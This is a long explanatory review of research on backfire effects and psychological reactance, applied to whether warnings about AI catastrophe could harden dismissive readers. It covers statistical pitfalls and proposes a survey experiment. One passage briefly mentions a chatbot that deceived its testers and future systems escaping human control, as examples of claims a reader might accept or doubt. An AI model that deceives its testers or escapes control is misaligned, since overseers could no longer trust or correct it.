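The appendix also repeats the original Stanford analysis on the 118 people who read one report on each side. As in 1979, each camp rated the report it agreed with as better research. Supporters of the death penalty rated the favourable report 3.24 points higher for quality, while opponents rated the unfavourable one 2.81 points higher. Both camps also said they had become more convinced of their own views. In the randomised comparisons, however, opponents who read two favourable reports ended up believing in deterrence more than opponents who read two unfavourable ones.

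In two of the experiments, Guess and Coppock questioned people again at least ten days later. The effects had shrunk but not reversed, so there was no delayed backfire. However, participants read or watched fairly calm material alone, and Guess and Coppock speculate that evidence might backfire and push people apart where opposing sides routinely insult each other.

### Repeating a myth, or frightening people about it

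Familiarity backfire has held up no better than worldview backfire. In one of the best published examples, Pluviano and colleagues (2017) tested ways of correcting vaccine myths on 120 people in Italy and the United Kingdom. One group read ten myths beside ten facts. Another saw photographs of unvaccinated children who had measles, mumps or rubella, as a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by describing a serious threat. A third saw a graphic comparing the risks of disease and vaccination, and a control group read unrelated health advice. A week later, the group that read the myths and facts believed more strongly than the control group that vaccines cause autism and have side effects. The photographs also appeared to backfire.

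Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in the United Kingdom. They reused the original materials and added a group that read only the myths, each labeled "myth" without explanation. If repetition causes backfire, this group should have shown it most clearly. They also asked seven questions about each outcome, instead of the earlier study's one, and recorded people's beliefs beforehand.

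No group ended up with stronger false beliefs than the control group, either immediately or a week later, and no group's false beliefs rose above their starting level. The list of myths and facts reduced false beliefs. With about 76 people in each group, Ecker and colleagues could have missed a small backfire, but the effects in the 2017 study had been fairly large.

A 2017 experiment by Swire and colleagues, summarised by Ecker and colleagues, went further in trying to make myths familiar. It presented each false claim three times and tested younger and older adults, some of them after three weeks. The corrections reduced belief in every condition. Ecker and colleagues add that in many supposed familiarity backfires, the correction has only worn off and belief has returned to its original level.

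Corrections might be more likely to backfire when people have never heard the false claim. Prike, Blackley and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people (*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, 2023). In one of their invented news reports, a Tokyo football club leaves out its star player, and the chairman explains that this was "not due to a failed drug test". Nobody in the report has suggested that it was, so the denial might make readers wonder whether the player failed one.

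In the first experiment, 276 people answered questions straight after reading such reports, and in the second, people answered a week later. The denials did not backfire in either experiment. For the third, Prike and colleagues chose stories in which readers would doubt the denial, and they found mixed evidence of backfire. A reader who distrusts a speaker may take a denial as a hint that the speaker has something to hide.

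That last result is the closest of these to the case of the clerk who takes AI warnings for a sales pitch, because it involves distrust of the message. But the readers in Prike and colleagues' study had no earlier opinion about the invented events, and they read a denial rather than a warning.

### Why false beliefs last without backfire

In 2015, 42% of Americans, including 51% of Republicans, still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan argued that backfire does not explain figures like these, and he disputed how people had read his own work.

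Nyhan and Reifler had concluded only that corrections "can sometimes increase" false beliefs in the group most inclined to hold them. Others then cited their paper as evidence that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive. Nyhan writes that the findings support neither claim. He cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) that found corrections moderately effective. Corrections were less effective on real-world politics, and the average effects may be too high if researchers published successes more readily than failures.

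Later work has not restored support for the effect. *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), an overview on the blog The Logic of Science, lists studies up to 2023 that failed to find it, several of which share authors with the original paper. Most of the evidence is American, but Sippitt describes an Australian experiment with 370 people in which corrections lowered belief in false claims about equally on the left and the right. Those claims probably did not challenge strong convictions, though.

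Nyhan offers several other reasons why false beliefs last. The effects of corrections fade. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 that share had returned to its earlier level. Corrections also rarely reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who had read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. People also keep hearing the false claim from politicians and commentators they trust, and many give the matter little thought.

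Americans were about as concerned about AI ending humanity in 2026 as in 2023. Part of the reason may be that warnings raised concern for only a week or two at a time, mostly among people who were already concerned.

### From correcting a fact to arguing for a forecast

The research on corrections probably overstates how far a warning about AI catastrophe would move a dismissive reader. A correction about crime can cite police figures, but there are no such figures on whether AI will kill everyone, so someone who warns of it has to argue from what AI systems can do now, how companies behave or what experts expect. A dismissive reader can accept all of that and still reject the conclusion, and can name experts who reject it too.

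It may also understate the risk of backfire, but that is harder to tell. In Wood and Porter's experiments, complicated claims made corrections weaker among conservatives but did not make them backfire. Manafort's attacks on the crime statistics seem to have had a similar effect on Trump's supporters. Both results suggest that room for dispute weakens a message without making it backfire, although even the complicated claims concerned checkable facts.

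Guess and Coppock's experiments come closer to testing responses to a forecast, because whether executions deter murder is a question of cause and effect that people can dispute indefinitely. Opponents of the death penalty still changed their views, but they had read what looked like new data, such as murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states. Few warnings about AI catastrophe can offer comparable data.

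Probability theory gives one way to see what a backfire would require. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be written as

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of hearing it if the danger is not real).

The insurance clerk puts the chance of extinction at 2 in 100. If she thinks companies would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, her estimate stays at 2. If she thinks the warnings are twice as likely when the danger is real, it rises to about 4. It falls to about 1 only if she thinks they are twice as likely when there is no danger, perhaps because she expects a company with a truly dangerous product to keep quiet about it. A backfire therefore requires her to treat the warning as evidence of safety, not just to distrust it. Guess and Coppock note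 that Bayesian reasoning can accommodate backfire when people interpret evidence in unusual ways. Real readers don't do this arithmetic, and anger might lower their estimates without it.

A warning can also change people's beliefs without changing their policy preferences. In the death-penalty experiment, opponents who read two favourable reports scored about one point higher on belief in deterrence than opponents who read two unfavourable ones, but only 0.23 points higher on support for the death penalty. Many people oppose executions for reasons unrelated to crime rates, so a change of mind about deterrence need not change their position. Similarly, Wood and Porter found no difference in policy preferences between people who saw corrections and people who did not.

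With AI, there are more steps between accepting a fact and supporting a policy. A reader may accept that a chatbot deceived its testers but not that future systems could escape human control. Another may accept both and raise her estimate of the risk of extinction, yet oppose new regulation because she distrusts the government more than the companies. A study that measured only whether readers believed the chatbot deceived its testers would overstate the warning's success, and one that measured only support for regulation could miss its effect on belief.

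This gap is more worrying in the vaccine research. In two studies, from 2014 and 2015, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues corrected false claims about vaccine safety. The corrections reduced belief in those claims, as Sippitt notes, but people who had been most concerned about side effects became less willing to vaccinate. A dismissive reader could respond to an AI warning in the same way, conceding that the risk is a little higher than he thought but opposing the proposed law more firmly.

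## How can a study mistake noise for backfire, or miss a real one?

Several small studies have reported backfire that larger ones did not find. The survey questions may be part of the reason. Many people answer the same question differently when asked a second time, even if they have heard nothing new in between. A question is reliable when the two sets of answers agree closely, which researchers usually express as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

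### Unreliable questions

*Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) reviewed 31 studies with 72 outcome measures. Backfire appeared on 37% of single-question measures (13 of 35), but on only 8% of those that combined several questions (3 of 37). Single questions are usually less reliable, because slips and misreadings partly cancel out when a researcher averages several answers. By a standard formula, if one question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four similar questions has a reliability of 0.8. The vaccine experiment that Ecker and colleagues failed to replicate fits this pattern, since the original used one question per outcome and the replication used several.

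That comparison can't show that the questions caused the difference, because studies with single questions may have differed in other ways. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues therefore measured reliability directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022). In two nearly identical experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10. One claim was that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Some participants read a correction of about 60 words after each claim, and a control group read none. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers measured the reliability of each claim's ratings by how consistent the control group's ratings were between the two times.

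The researchers then counted how many people raised their belief in a claim by two points or more. Among people who read the corrections, an average of 13% did so in the first experiment and 14% in the second. In the control group, which read no corrections, the figures were 24% and 25%. (The paper prints the second experiment's two figures the wrong way round.) The corrections roughly halved the number of such rises, and no claim had significantly more of them with a correction than without one. Without a control group, the rises among people who read the corrections might have looked like backfire in one person out of seven or eight.

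Claims with less reliable ratings had more of these rises among people who read the corrections. The correlation between reliability and the rate of rises was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. If worldview backfire caused the rises, they should have been most common for claims people thought important or believed strongly. But importance had no clear relationship with the rises in either experiment, and claims people believed more strongly had fewer of them, clearly so in the second experiment. Unfamiliar claims had more rises, but their ratings were also less reliable, and unfamiliarity explained little once the researchers accounted for reliability.

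These results are weaker evidence against the worldview explanation than they may seem. Swire-Thompson and her colleagues compared claims with one another, so they did not test whether a correction backfired among the few people who cared most about a claim. With only 21 claims, they could also have missed a moderate relationship. The link with reliability is nearly automatic, because when people answer a question erratically, more of them will happen to give a much higher number the second time, whatever they have read.

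Most of the earlier studies compared the averages of two groups. An unreliable question does not bias this comparison in either direction, but it makes the averages vary more, so small groups differ by chance more often. Researchers and journals may then be more willing to publish a striking reversal than a dull result.

Ratings can also be unstable because people have no settled opinion. That is probably common with AI catastrophe, since few people have had a reason to decide how likely it is.

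### Drift towards the average

Unreliable answers cause a second problem in studies that ask people about their views before and after a message. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, even if nothing has changed. This is called regression to the mean. Bland (2017), in *Errors of Measurement*, illustrates it with the pulse rates of 185 students, which two classmates measured separately during the same lesson. The average was about 73 beats a minute both times. Students whose first reading was between 55 and 65 averaged 66 on the second. Some of their first readings were too low by mistake, and the second classmate had no reason to make the same mistake.

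Suppose a survey asks how likely an AI catastrophe is, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer is 4 and the reliability is 0.7. If the average and the spread of the answers stay the same, then

expected second answer = average + reliability × (first answer − average).

For people who first answered 1, that gives 4 + 0.7 × (1 − 4) = 1.9. They seem to have become more worried, although nobody has shown them anything. The insurance clerk might have answered 1 because she had just read a column mocking the warnings, and might answer 2 on another evening. People who first answered 7 fall to 6.1.

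Now suppose that a warning backfires among the dismissive, lowering their answers by 0.5, and has no effect on the most worried.

| First answer | Second answer without the warning | Second answer with the warning | Change from before to after | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dismissive) | 1.9 | 1.4 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| 7 (worried) | 6.1 | 6.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

A researcher who showed everyone the warning would see only the change from before to after, and would wrongly conclude that the warning had persuaded the dismissive a little and backfired among the worried. Random assignment solves this problem because the treatment and control groups drift equally, so the difference between their second answers, 1.4 − 1.9 = −0.5, is the true effect.

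Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed how convincing an effect of this kind can look. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, the students saw a black box, which they were meant to believe hid the average rating from 200 other people. Half an hour later, they rated the faces again. A standard analysis found that their ratings had moved towards the group ratings, even though a computer had made these up and the students had never seen them. The computer had tended to assign lower group ratings to faces that a student had rated highly, and high ratings tend to fall the second time anyway. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first ratings, the effect disappeared.

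One of the vaccine studies in Swire-Thompson's review has a similar result. Horne and colleagues measured the attitudes of 315 adults before and after they read about vaccines or an unrelated subject. People who started with the most favourable attitudes seemed to show a backfire effect, which the researchers put down to regression to the mean.

The drift is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only people selected by their first score (Barnett and colleagues, 2005, *Regression to the mean*). Any study of dismissive people has to select them this way, so a before-and-after study without a control group is especially likely to miss a backfire among them.

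### The bottom of the scale

Someone who answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 7 cannot give a lower answer. This floor effect can hide a backfire even in a randomised experiment. In a group of 100 people who would all answer 1 without a warning, the warning might make 40 more dismissive and persuade 10 to answer 2. The 40 would still answer 1, so the average would rise to 1.1, which would look like slight persuasion. If the scale had continued below 1 and each of the 40 had moved down a point, the average would have fallen by 0.3.

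Because of regression to the mean, a study can still detect some backfire among people who first answered near the bottom of the scale. If the control group's average rises to 1.9 and the treatment group's rises only to 1.4, the difference will be visible. But this depends on people whose first answer was lower than usual for them. People who would answer 1 every time can't go any lower, and a worldview backfire seems most likely among them.

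A scale from 0 to 100 helps, since the clerk can then lower an answer from 2 to 1. For people who would answer 0, a researcher could offer choices such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The researcher should then compare ratios, because a fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 is less than one percentage point but a tenfold drop. Answers about such tiny chances may be noisy, though.

Researchers can also look for hardening in other outcomes. They can ask people how certain they are of their estimate, how much they trust the speaker and whether they would read another article about the risk. Better still, they can offer several articles and record which one each person opens. If the clerk's estimate stays at 2 in 100 but she goes from fairly sure of it to certain, the warning has not backfired by that measure, but she may be harder to persuade next time.

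Written answers and rating scales can give different results. In the third experiment by Prike and colleagues, participants explained events in their own words. Those with reason to distrust a denial relied on the denied claim more than those who had seen no denial. One reader of the denial reasoned that the government had denied that a sports arena caused its deficit, "so it is probably due to the sports arena". The rating scales showed no backfire. The written answers may have picked up a backfire that the scales missed, or one of the two results may be due to chance.

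### How many people a test needs

Suppose that a survey of 2,000 people finds that 15% are dismissive. That gives 300 people, or 150 in each group after random assignment. The standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone produces between the two averages, is

√(1/150 + 1/150) ≈ 0.115 standard deviations.

A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If it is 1.5 points among dismissive people on the seven-point scale, 0.1 standard deviations is 0.15 points.

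Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, gives a rule for planning such studies. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. With 150 people in each group, the standard error is 0.115 standard deviations, so the effect has to be about 0.32 standard deviations. The warning would have to move dismissive people by almost half a point on the seven-point scale. One article probably can't change a firm opinion that much in either direction.

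To detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a study needs 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.1)² = 1,568 people in each group, or 3,136 dismissive people altogether. If dismissive people make up 15% of the population, the researcher has to survey about 21,000 people to find that many. At 7%, the lowest share in the polls, the number is about 45,000.

If the warning really lowered belief by 0.1 standard deviations, the survey of 2,000 would have only about a 14% chance of detecting a significant backfire. With groups of 150, a difference has to reach about 0.23 standard deviations to be significant, so any significant backfire estimate would be more than twice the true effect. Gelman gives the example of a study with a 10% chance of detecting an effect, where significant estimates are on average more than three times too large. If a weak backfire is real, many small studies can therefore miss it while a few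 greatly overstate it.

Small groups also cause mistakes when researchers compare dismissive people with everyone else. Suppose that a warning raises concern by 0.2 standard deviations both among the 300 dismissive people in a survey and among the other 1,700. The result is clearly significant in the larger group but not in the smaller one, so a careless reader would wrongly conclude that the warning failed on dismissive people. To avoid this, the researcher has to test the difference between the two effects, which can take far more people. In Gelman's calculation, the two groups are the same size, and the difference between their effects is half as large as the average effect. The difference also has twice the standard error, which makes it four times smaller relative to its error, so detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people as detecting the average effect.

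### Subgroups chosen afterwards

Worldview backfire has appeared almost only in subgroups, which have varied from study to study. Swire-Thompson's review lists people with the least favourable views of vaccines, people worried about side effects, Republicans, Republicans with a strong interest in politics, well-informed supporters of Sarah Palin, and right-wing participants who paid attention.

If a message has no effect on anyone, chance still produces a statistically significant reversal in about 2.5% of tests. A researcher who examines 20 separate subgroups has a 40% chance (1 − 0.975²⁰) of finding at least one false backfire. Readers who hear only about that subgroup cannot allow for the other 19. In the 2022 experiments, for example, belief in the Marmite claim was significantly higher after the correction than in the control group's first ratings. That was one of 42 such comparisons,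 and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims tested.

Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in Medicine*, addressed the same problem in clinical trials, where readers often can't tell how many subgroups the investigators examined or whether they chose them after seeing the data.

Researchers can also find a reason for almost any result after seeing it. If a warning backfires among people who know a lot about AI, they can suggest that those people had more counterarguments, and if it backfires among people who know little, that they misunderstood it. The one apparent backfire in Guess and Coppock's experiments came from people who said that gun control was unimportant to them, whereas the theory predicts backfire among those who care most. If it had come from that group, it might have been mistaken for confirmation of the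 theory.

Researchers who study dismissive people have to analyze a subgroup, but they can define it and publish their planned analysis before collecting any data. A backfire effect found that way is much stronger evidence than one of the same size found by searching through many subgroups afterward.

### A test that could settle the question

A researcher could start by asking 21,000 people how likely an AI catastrophe is, in a survey that also covers other subjects. A few weeks later, she would invite the 3,100 or so dismissive respondents to a second survey and ask them again before they read anything. Bland recommends this second measurement because when people are selected for extreme answers, those answers are a biased measure of their real opinions. She would therefore use the first answer to choose participants and the second as the baseline for the analysis. Some people will no longer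 be dismissive in the second survey. They should stay in the main analysis, but the researcher can also plan a separate one for people who were dismissive both times.

She would then randomly assign half of them to read the warning and the other half to read something of the same length that neither supports nor disputes it, such as an article on how computer chips are made. Everyone would answer several questions about the likelihood of catastrophe right afterwards and again a few weeks later, including one that offers very small probabilities as answers. She would name one main outcome in advance and treat certainty, trust and willingness to read more as separate results.

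Asking people for their views before the message as well as after it also makes the estimate more precise. Most political scientists still ask only afterwards, according to *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) cites an estimate that asking both times can reduce the number of people needed by 40% to 80%. The reduction would be smaller among dismissive people if they all gave the same first answer, because that answer couldn't help predict differences in their second answers. A question with finer answer choices would recover some of the reduction.

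Asking for people's opinion before the warning may also weaken the measured effect. Jordan and colleagues ran six experiments with 13,163 people and varied whether participants gave their opinion beforehand. Three of the experiments, each run on three samples, compared separate groups, as a test of AI warnings would. In all nine comparisons, the measured effect was 10% to 56% smaller when people had already given their opinion, though only three of the differences were statistically significant. Perhaps people like to appear consistent, which would shrink a backfire as well as a persuasive effect. A gap of some weeks between the first questions and the warning therefore seems prudent.

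The researcher should compare the two groups' final answers, adjusting for their first answers. Bland advises against subtracting the first answer from the last. If the group that reads the warning happens to start a little lower, it will drift up more than the other group, and a researcher who subtracts would mistake that extra rise for an effect of the warning.

A real backfire could disappear from the data if people leave partway through. Dismissive readers who find the warning insulting may close the survey, and those who remain will be milder than the control group. *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* notes that the gains from asking people more than once depend on not losing participants in the process. The researcher should ask everyone for a final answer, including those who stopped reading, and report how many people left each group.

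Participants who guess a study's purpose tend to give the answer they think the researcher wants, which here would probably be that they are more concerned. Swire-Thompson's review mentions an experiment on correcting false information in which almost everyone guessed the purpose. Putting the final questions in a survey that seems unrelated would make the purpose harder to guess.

Testing one article also can't show how people respond to every warning. Testing each additional warning would require another 1,568 dismissive people, which means adding about 10,500 people to the first survey. That survey could ask why people dismiss the risk, to check whether a warning persuades those who doubt AI's abilities but makes those who suspect a sales pitch more dismissive. Each of those groups would also need thousands of people.

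With 1,568 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 0.07 standard deviations. An estimate of −0.1 would be good evidence of backfire, with a plausible range from −0.17 to −0.03. If the estimate were zero, any backfire would be unlikely to exceed 0.07 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

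## What is reactance, and when does it cancel a message's effect?

Reactance is the anger and counterarguing that arise when a message seems to threaten someone's freedom to think or act. For example, if the newspaper article tells the insurance clerk that she must stop using chatbots, she may resent being given an order. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966, and communication researchers have since tested it mainly on health campaigns. Unlike worldview backfire, reactance does not require a threat to anyone's politics or identity, so an order could provoke it even in a person with no settled opinion about AI.

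### From a freedom to its restoration

*Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) sets out Brehm's theory of reactance in four steps. The first is a freedom that a person believes she has and feels able to use. Brehm counted attitudes and emotions as well as actions, so the freedom to think that AI extinction is nonsense qualifies.

Next, something makes that freedom harder to exercise. In persuasion, this is usually someone's attempt to influence her, and almost any persuasive message does it to some degree. People also resist more when they can tell that a speaker means to persuade them, according to *Don't Tread on Me*, a review of the theory by Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026).

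The threat then arouses reactance, which Brehm understood as a motivation to get the freedom back. The more the freedom matters to her, the stronger the motivation should be.

Finally, she tries to restore the freedom, either directly, by doing what the message forbids or refusing what it recommends, or indirectly. A student annoyed by a campaign against binge drinking might indirectly restore the freedom by finding binge drinking more appealing, spending time with people who binge, insulting the campaigners, or deciding that binge drinking isn't much of a problem.

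That last response matters most here because deciding that the danger isn't real would count as a backfire in a study of AI warnings. But the clerk can also react by calling the newspaper gullible, or by taking extra pleasure in using her chatbot the next morning, and still put the chance of extinction at 2 in 100.

Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who felt safe and certain beforehand, while people who felt uncertain reacted about the same to a controlling message as to a supportive one. Many people who dismiss AI risk presumably feel safe from it, so they may be especially prone to reactance. However, the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports several studies in which younger people showed more reactance than older ones, and Americans who are unconcerned about AI extinction seem to be older than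 average.

### How researchers measure it

For decades nobody measured reactance. Brehm and Sharon Brehm wrote in 1981 that it could only be inferred from its effects. This made the theory hard to test, because when researchers blamed reactance for a message's failure, the failure was often their only evidence that reactance had occurred.

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen ran two experiments with messages about flossing and student drinking, some of which threatened people's freedom more than others. They compared four descriptions of reactance: only counterarguing, only anger, both with separate effects on persuasion, or both so intertwined that their effects could not be told apart. The intertwined version fit participants' answers best on both topics, with anger and counterarguing contributing about equally. Reynolds-Tylus lists more than a dozen later studies that support this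 version, along with a 2013 analysis by Stephen Rains that pooled 20 studies with a total of 4,942 participants.

In Dillard and Shen's method, people rate from 0 to 4 how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated the message made them. They also write down what they were thinking as they read. Research assistants divide these notes into single thoughts, remove the feelings and anything irrelevant, and count the negative thoughts that remain.

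Researchers separately measure whether people felt the message threatened their freedom by asking how much they agree with statements such as "The message threatened my freedom to choose", "The message tried to make a decision for me" and "The message tried to pressure me".

These questions about freedom are needed because messages also annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar. If the clerk reads a calm article about AI and writes "another sales pitch", the assistants will count a negative thought, although the article has not told her to do anything. Without the questions, researchers could easily mistake dismissive people's disagreement for strong reactance.

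### How much persuasion is lost

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the most recent large synthesis on forceful language, pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. It tested whether forceful language makes people feel their freedom is threatened, whether that feeling arouses reactance, and whether reactance makes them less willing to accept the advice.

Petrova (2026) reported in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* that the evidence supported each link, but that the last one was "relatively weak" and results varied widely between studies. The forceful messages used phrases such as "must" and "have to", sweeping claims, exclamation marks or statements that the reader had no choice, while the milder ones used words such as "could" and "consider". Adding more forceful features to a message did not reliably make people react more strongly.

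A second synthesis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025), combined 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024.

| Link | Correlation | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful wording and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Forceful wording and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

Multiplying the links gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion the forceful wording loses. If equal numbers of people read each wording, a correlation of 0.21 means that the forceful wording raises anger by about 0.43 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of anger goes with 0.23 standard deviations less persuasion, so the loss through anger is 0.43 × 0.23, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The loss through negative thoughts is about 0.06. Anger and negative thoughts overlap, so the combined loss is probably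 less than their sum of 0.16.

The true loss could be even smaller, because the researchers could randomly assign the wording but not people's anger. A smoker who has no intention of quitting is likely to get angry at an anti-smoking message and reject it, but he would have rejected it even if it hadn't angered him. The correlation between anger and persuasion includes people like him.

The loss could also be larger for AI warnings. Most of these studies used ordinary health audiences, and people who reject a message's premise may be easier to provoke. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments with environmental appeals in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every version of the message. Reactance was also more closely tied to poor ratings of the message in these experiments, with standardised coefficients between −0.21 and −0.52. But participants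 were rating how effective the message was, which is weak evidence about their own beliefs. Ma and colleagues also left out messages about helping others, such as appeals for organ donors, so their results may not apply to a danger that affects everyone.

The correlations in this research come from comparisons between forceful and mild wording, so they can't show that forceful messages backfire. A forceful message could persuade less than a mild one and still persuade more than no message at all. News of the research often makes it sound like evidence of backfire anyway. *Ditch the directives*, a Hong Kong Baptist University press release about Li and Shi's work, said that forceful language drives audiences "to do the exact opposite of what is requested". Similarly, in a much-cited 1991 experiment, Bensley and Wu found that students drank more after a high-threat message about alcohol than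 after a low-threat one, but that difference alone doesn't show that either group drank more than it would have without a message.

### When reactance would reverse a message

A message can annoy people and persuade them at the same time. Statisticians separate the two by writing

total effect = direct effect + (increase in reactance × effect of reactance on belief).

The direct effect is everything the message does by other routes, such as giving the reader a good argument or a fact she did not know. Suppose that it is +0.25 standard deviations, that the message raises reactance by 0.4, and that each unit of reactance lowers belief by 0.3. Then

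total effect = 0.25 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.25 − 0.12 = +0.13.

Reactance has removed about half of the message's effect, but readers still end up more concerned than if they had never seen it. The message backfires only if reactance lowers concern by more than the message directly raises it. If the direct effect stays at 0.25 and each standard deviation of reactance still lowers concern by 0.3, the message would have to raise reactance by more than 0.83 standard deviations, about twice the increase in anger that forceful wording produced in Li and Shi's analysis.

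The condition is much easier to meet when the argument itself does little. In this invented example, three kinds of reader get equally annoyed.

| Reader | Direct effect | Effect through reactance | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the argument | +0.25 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| Sceptical | +0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Dismissive | +0.05 | −0.12 | −0.07 |

Reactance exactly cancels the message's effect on the sceptical reader and makes it backfire slightly on the dismissive one, although he is no angrier than the others. So even ordinary amounts of reactance could make a warning backfire on people whom its arguments barely persuade, and dismissive people are the most likely to be among them.

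In experiments by Guess and Coppock, opponents generally moved towards the arguments they saw. The measured effects already included any reactance, so this is some evidence against the idea that reactance cancels a message's effect. But the material was mostly calm, so the results are weaker evidence about messages that tell people what to do.

A randomised experiment measures a message's total effect on belief without asking people whether it made them angry. Splitting that effect into a direct part and a part that works through reactance requires an estimate of how anger changes belief, and that estimate usually comes from correlations.

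The vaccination experiment in *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) shows how the calculation works with real answers. In April 2021, researchers recruited 190 Americans who had not finished their COVID-19 vaccinations. Each person saw a mock social media post from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One version asked people to "please choose" to get a vaccine, and another said "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!"

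The forceful post raised participants' sense of threatened freedom by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each additional point was associated with 0.47 standard deviations more reactance, and each standard deviation of reactance with a 0.54-point less favourable attitude to the vaccines. Multiplying the three figures gives a loss of 0.24 points on the seven-point attitude scale. Every participant saw a post, so we can't tell from this study whether the forceful version was worse than no post at all. Few participants were opposed to vaccination, since 108 of the 190 had already had a first dose and the average attitude was 5.98 out of 7.

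### Which parts of an AI warning threaten a freedom?

Warnings about AI catastrophe often combine a forecast with a demand, and the theory suggests that readers will react differently to each. If a clerk drafts letters with a chatbot every day, an article telling her to stop would threaten a habit. Li and Shi found that reactance to forceful wording depended partly on how often people repeat the behaviour. According to Hong Kong Baptist University, resistance was stronger for repeated behaviours, and stronger to text than to video.

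A demand that companies stop building more powerful AI imposes less on readers personally. Few of them build AI, and according to Brehm, people can't feel the loss of a freedom they never thought they had. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* describes a 2026 study by Bilfinger and colleagues in which climate messages seemed more threatening when they asked people to change their own behaviour than when they discussed political measures. A software developer or a customer looking forward to the next model might take a ban on AI development more personally.

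Other phrases pressure readers to adopt an opinion. Forceful messages in reactance experiments have included "it is impossible to deny" and "stop the denial", and an article claiming that only a fool could doubt the danger would apply similar pressure. This is probably the riskiest wording for dismissive readers, because it threatens their freedom to hold the opinion the article is meant to change, and the simplest way to assert that freedom is to hold the opinion more firmly.

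Experiments may overstate how much reactance ordinary messages provoke when they use cruder wording than real warnings usually do. *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, a study of organ donation campaigns, criticises an earlier experiment whose message began "Stop the denial!" and said that any reasonable person would agree to be a donor. Campaigners would be unlikely to write such a message.

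A claim that catastrophe is inevitable doesn't tell readers to do anything, but it is absolute, and Ma and colleagues counted absolute claims as forceful language. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that people who see no way to regain a freedom tend to stop trying and feel helpless. A reader who believed that nothing could prevent extinction might respond that way, but the clerk, who does not believe it, can keep her freedom by continuing to disagree.

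A bare statement of probability should provoke the least reactance. If the article reports that some researchers put the chance of extinction at 5% and explains how they reached that figure, the clerk can judge it for herself. She may still suspect that the writer wants to change her mind, and fear alone can arouse some reactance. To find out which part of a warning people resent, a researcher would need to compare versions that have the same forecast and evidence and differ only in their demands on the reader.

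One warning could make people either more or less receptive to the next. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that a person who is still angry about one threat to their freedom becomes more sensitive to the next, which they call a reactive spiral. But Schumpe and colleagues found in 2020 that an irritating first message could work as a decoy. People vented their annoyance on it and were then more receptive to the message that followed. If both ideas hold for AI, a strident article might either harden a skeptical reader against a measured one or make the measured one look reasonable, perhaps depending on whether the reader has had a chance to vent.

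### Do the remedies work?

The most studied remedy is to remind people that they are free to choose. In a 2007 experiment by the communication researcher Claude Miller and others, students read a message promoting exercise. Those whose version ended with "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself" felt less threatened than those who read a neutral ending. Later results were mixed. Bessarabova and colleagues found in 2017 that such an ending helped a forceful message about recycling but made no difference to a mild one, and Rosenberg and colleagues warn that it can be counterproductive after mild wording. Quick and colleagues found that a reminder didn't help radio advertisements for organ donation, perhaps because it was under ten words long, while those in the earlier studies had more than fifty.

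A similar phrase works well when people ask strangers for favours. *The effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* pooled 52 experiments with 19,528 people, in which some requests, such as one for bus fare, ended with the words "But you are free to accept or refuse". The phrase increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, and by more when people asked face to face. However, only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias. Giving a stranger bus fare also doesn't require believing anything new, so the result may not extend to a newspaper article about extinction.

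Offering more than one way to comply can help too. Shen (2015), in *Antecedents to psychological reactance*, tested messages about skin cancer on 814 people, some of whom could choose between two precautions, such as sunscreen or protective clothing. The choice reduced reactance, especially when the wording was forceful. An AI warning could mention several policies instead of insisting on one. That might appeal to a reader who accepts the danger but dislikes a particular law, though it offers little to someone who thinks no policy is needed.

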